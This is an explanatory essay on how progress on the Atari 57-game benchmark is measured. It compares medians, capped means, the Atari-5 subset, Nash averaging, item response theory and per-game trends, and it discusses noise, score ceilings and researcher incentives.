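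Some rankings also depended on the summary statistic. Newer agents tended to do better by the median or IQM, but seemed to do worse on games where they were below human level. The median could therefore rise while scores on the weakest games fell.

Luck especially distorts a record series, because each new record is the highest of many results. If the scores of ten equally good agents each have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Small steps in the series may therefore be only luck, but the rise in the median from 79% to about 2,000% is far too large for luck to explain.

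### How much do the games overlap?

Many of the scores in the 57-game set rise and fall together, so the set provides fewer than 57 separate tests. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) collected results for 62 algorithms and found that the five games that best predict the median score over the whole set are Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. A weighted sum of the logarithms of these five scores predicts the logarithm of the median with an R² of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit) and a typical error of about 10%.

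The seven games from the 2013 DQN paper give a much larger error, 39%. Even Name This Game alone gives a smaller error, 27%. An agent's human-normalised score in that game is usually close to its median over all 57 games.

These errors probably slightly understate the errors for new agents, because the five games were chosen from nearly four million possible sets and fit the available data partly by luck. Aitchison and colleagues tested their choice on four algorithms from a later paper. The predicted medians were 13% to 26% too low, but the order was right except for two algorithms with almost equal predictions. Five games are enough to tell a median of 200% from one of 400%, but not 129% from 133%.

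The five games also explain 71.5% of the variation in the logarithms of all the scores. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, both maze games with pursuing enemies, are the most closely correlated pair. An algorithm that improves at one will usually improve at the other, so rising scores in both games are not much better evidence of general progress than rising scores in one.

The hard-exploration games are the main exception. The five chosen games predict their scores poorly, so a forecast of the median is little help in predicting progress on Montezuma's Revenge. Skiing is even negatively correlated with some games, including Frostbite (−0.55), probably because agents easily learn to race downhill and ignore the gates, which gives a poor score at the end.

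Overlap between tasks can even reverse a ranking. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) give an example in which agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task, which suits C, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88. C moves from last to first, although no agent has improved at any task.

Their remedy, *Nash averaging*, sets the task weights through an imaginary contest. One player chooses a mixture of agents to raise the score, while an opponent chooses a mixture of tasks to lower it. At the equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their mixture, the opponent's mixture gives the task weights.

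Suppose agent A scores 1 in game X and 0 in game Y, while agent B scores 0 in X and 1 in Y. Nash averaging gives each game half the weight, so both agents average 0.5. Adding a second copy of X would put A ahead by 0.67 to 0.33 in an ordinary average. Nash averaging splits X's half of the weight between the two copies, so the agents stay tied at 0.5.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 54 Atari games and 20 agents, including a human player and random play. Only five games received any weight: Double Dunk (32%), Centipede (29%), Private Eye (22%), Asterix (13%) and Montezuma's Revenge (about 5%). Under this weighting, the human tied with the best programs, although several programs beat the human on the ordinary average. The team concluded that agents had not yet surpassed humans and that the Atari set favours games that suit current agents.

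This is a useful warning about the choice of games, but it is too strong as a judgment of the agents. The opponent picks games where agents do badly, so the method measures whether an agent has weaknesses rather than how well it usually plays. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a few tasks may decide the result even when data is plentiful, and that users can't give more weight to the tasks they consider important. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) simulated evaluations using scores from the Agent57 paper and found that Nash averaging recovered the overall ranking poorly, though simple averaging also did badly.

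Nash averaging is also a poor fit for trends because its weights depend on which agents are in the comparison, so adding a new agent can change the scores of all the old ones. A newer method, from *Deviation Ratings* (2025), also rates agents mainly on hard games that at least some of them can solve, and it gives old agents very low ratings because they couldn't solve those games. Such ratings can identify the best current agents, but they would poorly measure how much DQN improved on its predecessors.

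### Difficulty and ability

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied it to about 40 learning methods on 49 Atari games. They counted a score of at least 100% of human level as a correct answer. The chance of success is

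P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the game's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the game separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent with θ = b has an even chance. If a = 2, an agent one unit above the game's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and an agent one unit below it 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a success reveals less about the agent.

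Four games had negative discrimination, which means that weaker agents were more likely to reach human level. Such games make an average harder to interpret, whatever their difficulty rating. One was Tennis, where an agent can avoid losing points by never serving. Its difficulty rating of 8.22, the highest of any game, is misleading because, with a discrimination of −0.13, the formula gives an agent of ability 0 a 74% chance of success.

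The analysis left out eight games because either no method reached human level, as in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and five others, or every method did, as in Krull. The model therefore had no estimate for some of the games where progress later came in jumps. For the remaining games, ranking agents by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by average score.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also propose a measure of *generality*. They group games by difficulty, calculate how much an agent's scores vary within each group, and take the inverse of the total variance. An agent that does well in all the easy games and badly in all the hard ones counts as general, while one that succeeds in half of the easy games and half of the hard ones does not. The measure helps distinguish broad progress from success with one type of game, but it has to be considered alongside ability,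 because an agent that fails at everything also has no variance and therefore has perfect generality.

Researchers now use the same theory beyond games. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index as a standard application. The index uses AI models' results on many benchmarks to place them on one scale. The paper also notes that the choice of scale for an underlying ability is arbitrary. A score of 4 therefore doesn't mean twice as much ability as a score of 2, and a curve that bends upward on one scale can be straight on another.

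### Why follow single games?

A chart for each game avoids these choices about weights. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) plotted Atari results game by game in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a notebook published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. They used a program to read the score tables in published papers, and labelled no-op starts and human starts separately. They concluded that learning agents played most of the games better than humans, but not all. Charts like these show which games were the exceptions, which a median can't. The project stopped after 2017, before the largest jumps in Montezuma's Revenge.

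Results on single games can also help explain why an agent improved. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that R2D2 passed the human score in Skiing when they raised its discount factor to 0.9999. This supports the explanation that agents had failed at Skiing because its penalties come so late. Using the same value for every game made R2D2 very unstable and lowered its overall performance, so an aggregate score would have hidden the improvement in Skiing.

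Surround is a similar case. R2D2 achieved the best possible score, but Never Give Up, which is based on R2D2, did about as badly as random play. In Surround, the player scores by trapping an opponent, and play then returns to the initial position. An agent given a bonus for reaching new situations can therefore get more reward by wandering around than by scoring. Giving the bonus its own network made the score nearly optimal. The median across all games can't show that a method for finding rewards in one game was preventing an agent from collecting them in another.

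### Noise, fame and ceilings

The same detail makes single games unreliable as a measure of general progress. In Bank Heist, MEME averaged 15,563 points after 200 million frames and 87,793 after a billion, according to Kapturowski and colleagues. The later average is more than five times the earlier one, but its standard deviation across five runs was 104,612, which gives a standard error of about 47,000. MEME's usual score could therefore be closer to Agent57's 17,274 points than its average is.

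With 57 games, some will seem to improve sharply by chance. If each game had an independent 5% chance of a misleading jump, a paper covering all 57 would contain about three on average and have about a 95% chance of at least one. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* also found that the ranking of eight agents, including a human and random play, differed considerably from the overall ranking in 15 of the 57 games. A game picked at random would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of giving a quite different ranking.

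Researchers don't pick games at random, however. Aitchison and colleagues document that papers have used many different subsets, from DQN's original seven games to the three hard-exploration games in the video experiments. Montezuma's Revenge became famous because DQN failed at it, which led researchers to design and tune methods for it. A steep rise in scores on that game may show what the field can do when it concentrates on one problem, but neglected games may not have benefited.

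Score ceilings can hide progress. Most algorithms easily reach the low maximum scores in Pong and Tennis, so a flat line in Pong after 2015 doesn't mean that learning methods stopped improving. Aitchison and colleagues found that scores in these two games have almost no power to predict the median score across the whole set.

Researchers' behaviour can also make a series of records smoother. Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, suggests that people often stop improving a result once it passes the previous record. His example is batch normalisation, a technique for stabilising the signals inside a network. Removing it from later image-recognition systems would make them much worse, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. If its designers stopped there because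 they already had the record, that small drop understates how much the technique could improve results.

One reader objected that gains are bound to look small when the error is already close to zero. Others replied that incentives can add points to a curve without ruling out a sudden advance. The evidence for Greenblatt's argument comes from image recognition, and the Atari results fit it only partly. R2D2's median was more than four times Ape-X's, and Go-Explore raised the record in Montezuma's Revenge more than elevenfold, so those teams didn't stop at a narrow win. Greenblatt allows for this when a large improvement is easy to get. Incentives may still have smoothed some of the smaller steps in the median, but nobody appears to have measured this.

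### Which trend answers which question?

The median or IQM best shows whether learning methods have become better at games in general, provided the agents had the same number of frames and the same test rules. These summaries average out much of the noise, and no single famous game can move them far. They also seem easier to forecast, as Brundage's experience in 2017 suggests. But they are smooth partly because they leave out the worst games, so a steady median is poor evidence that progress has no sudden steps.

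The capped mean and the 5th percentile are more useful than the median for judging whether one method can cope with every game. Agent57 set a record on both of these measures, but not on the median, because MuZero's was already higher.

Trends for single games best show what agents still can't do and which changes finally let them succeed. To measure how often scores jump, a researcher has to choose the games before seeing the results, because a list of games famous for their jumps will make jumps look common. As a compromise, Aitchison and colleagues recommend using a summary for general performance and reporting the hard-exploration games separately.
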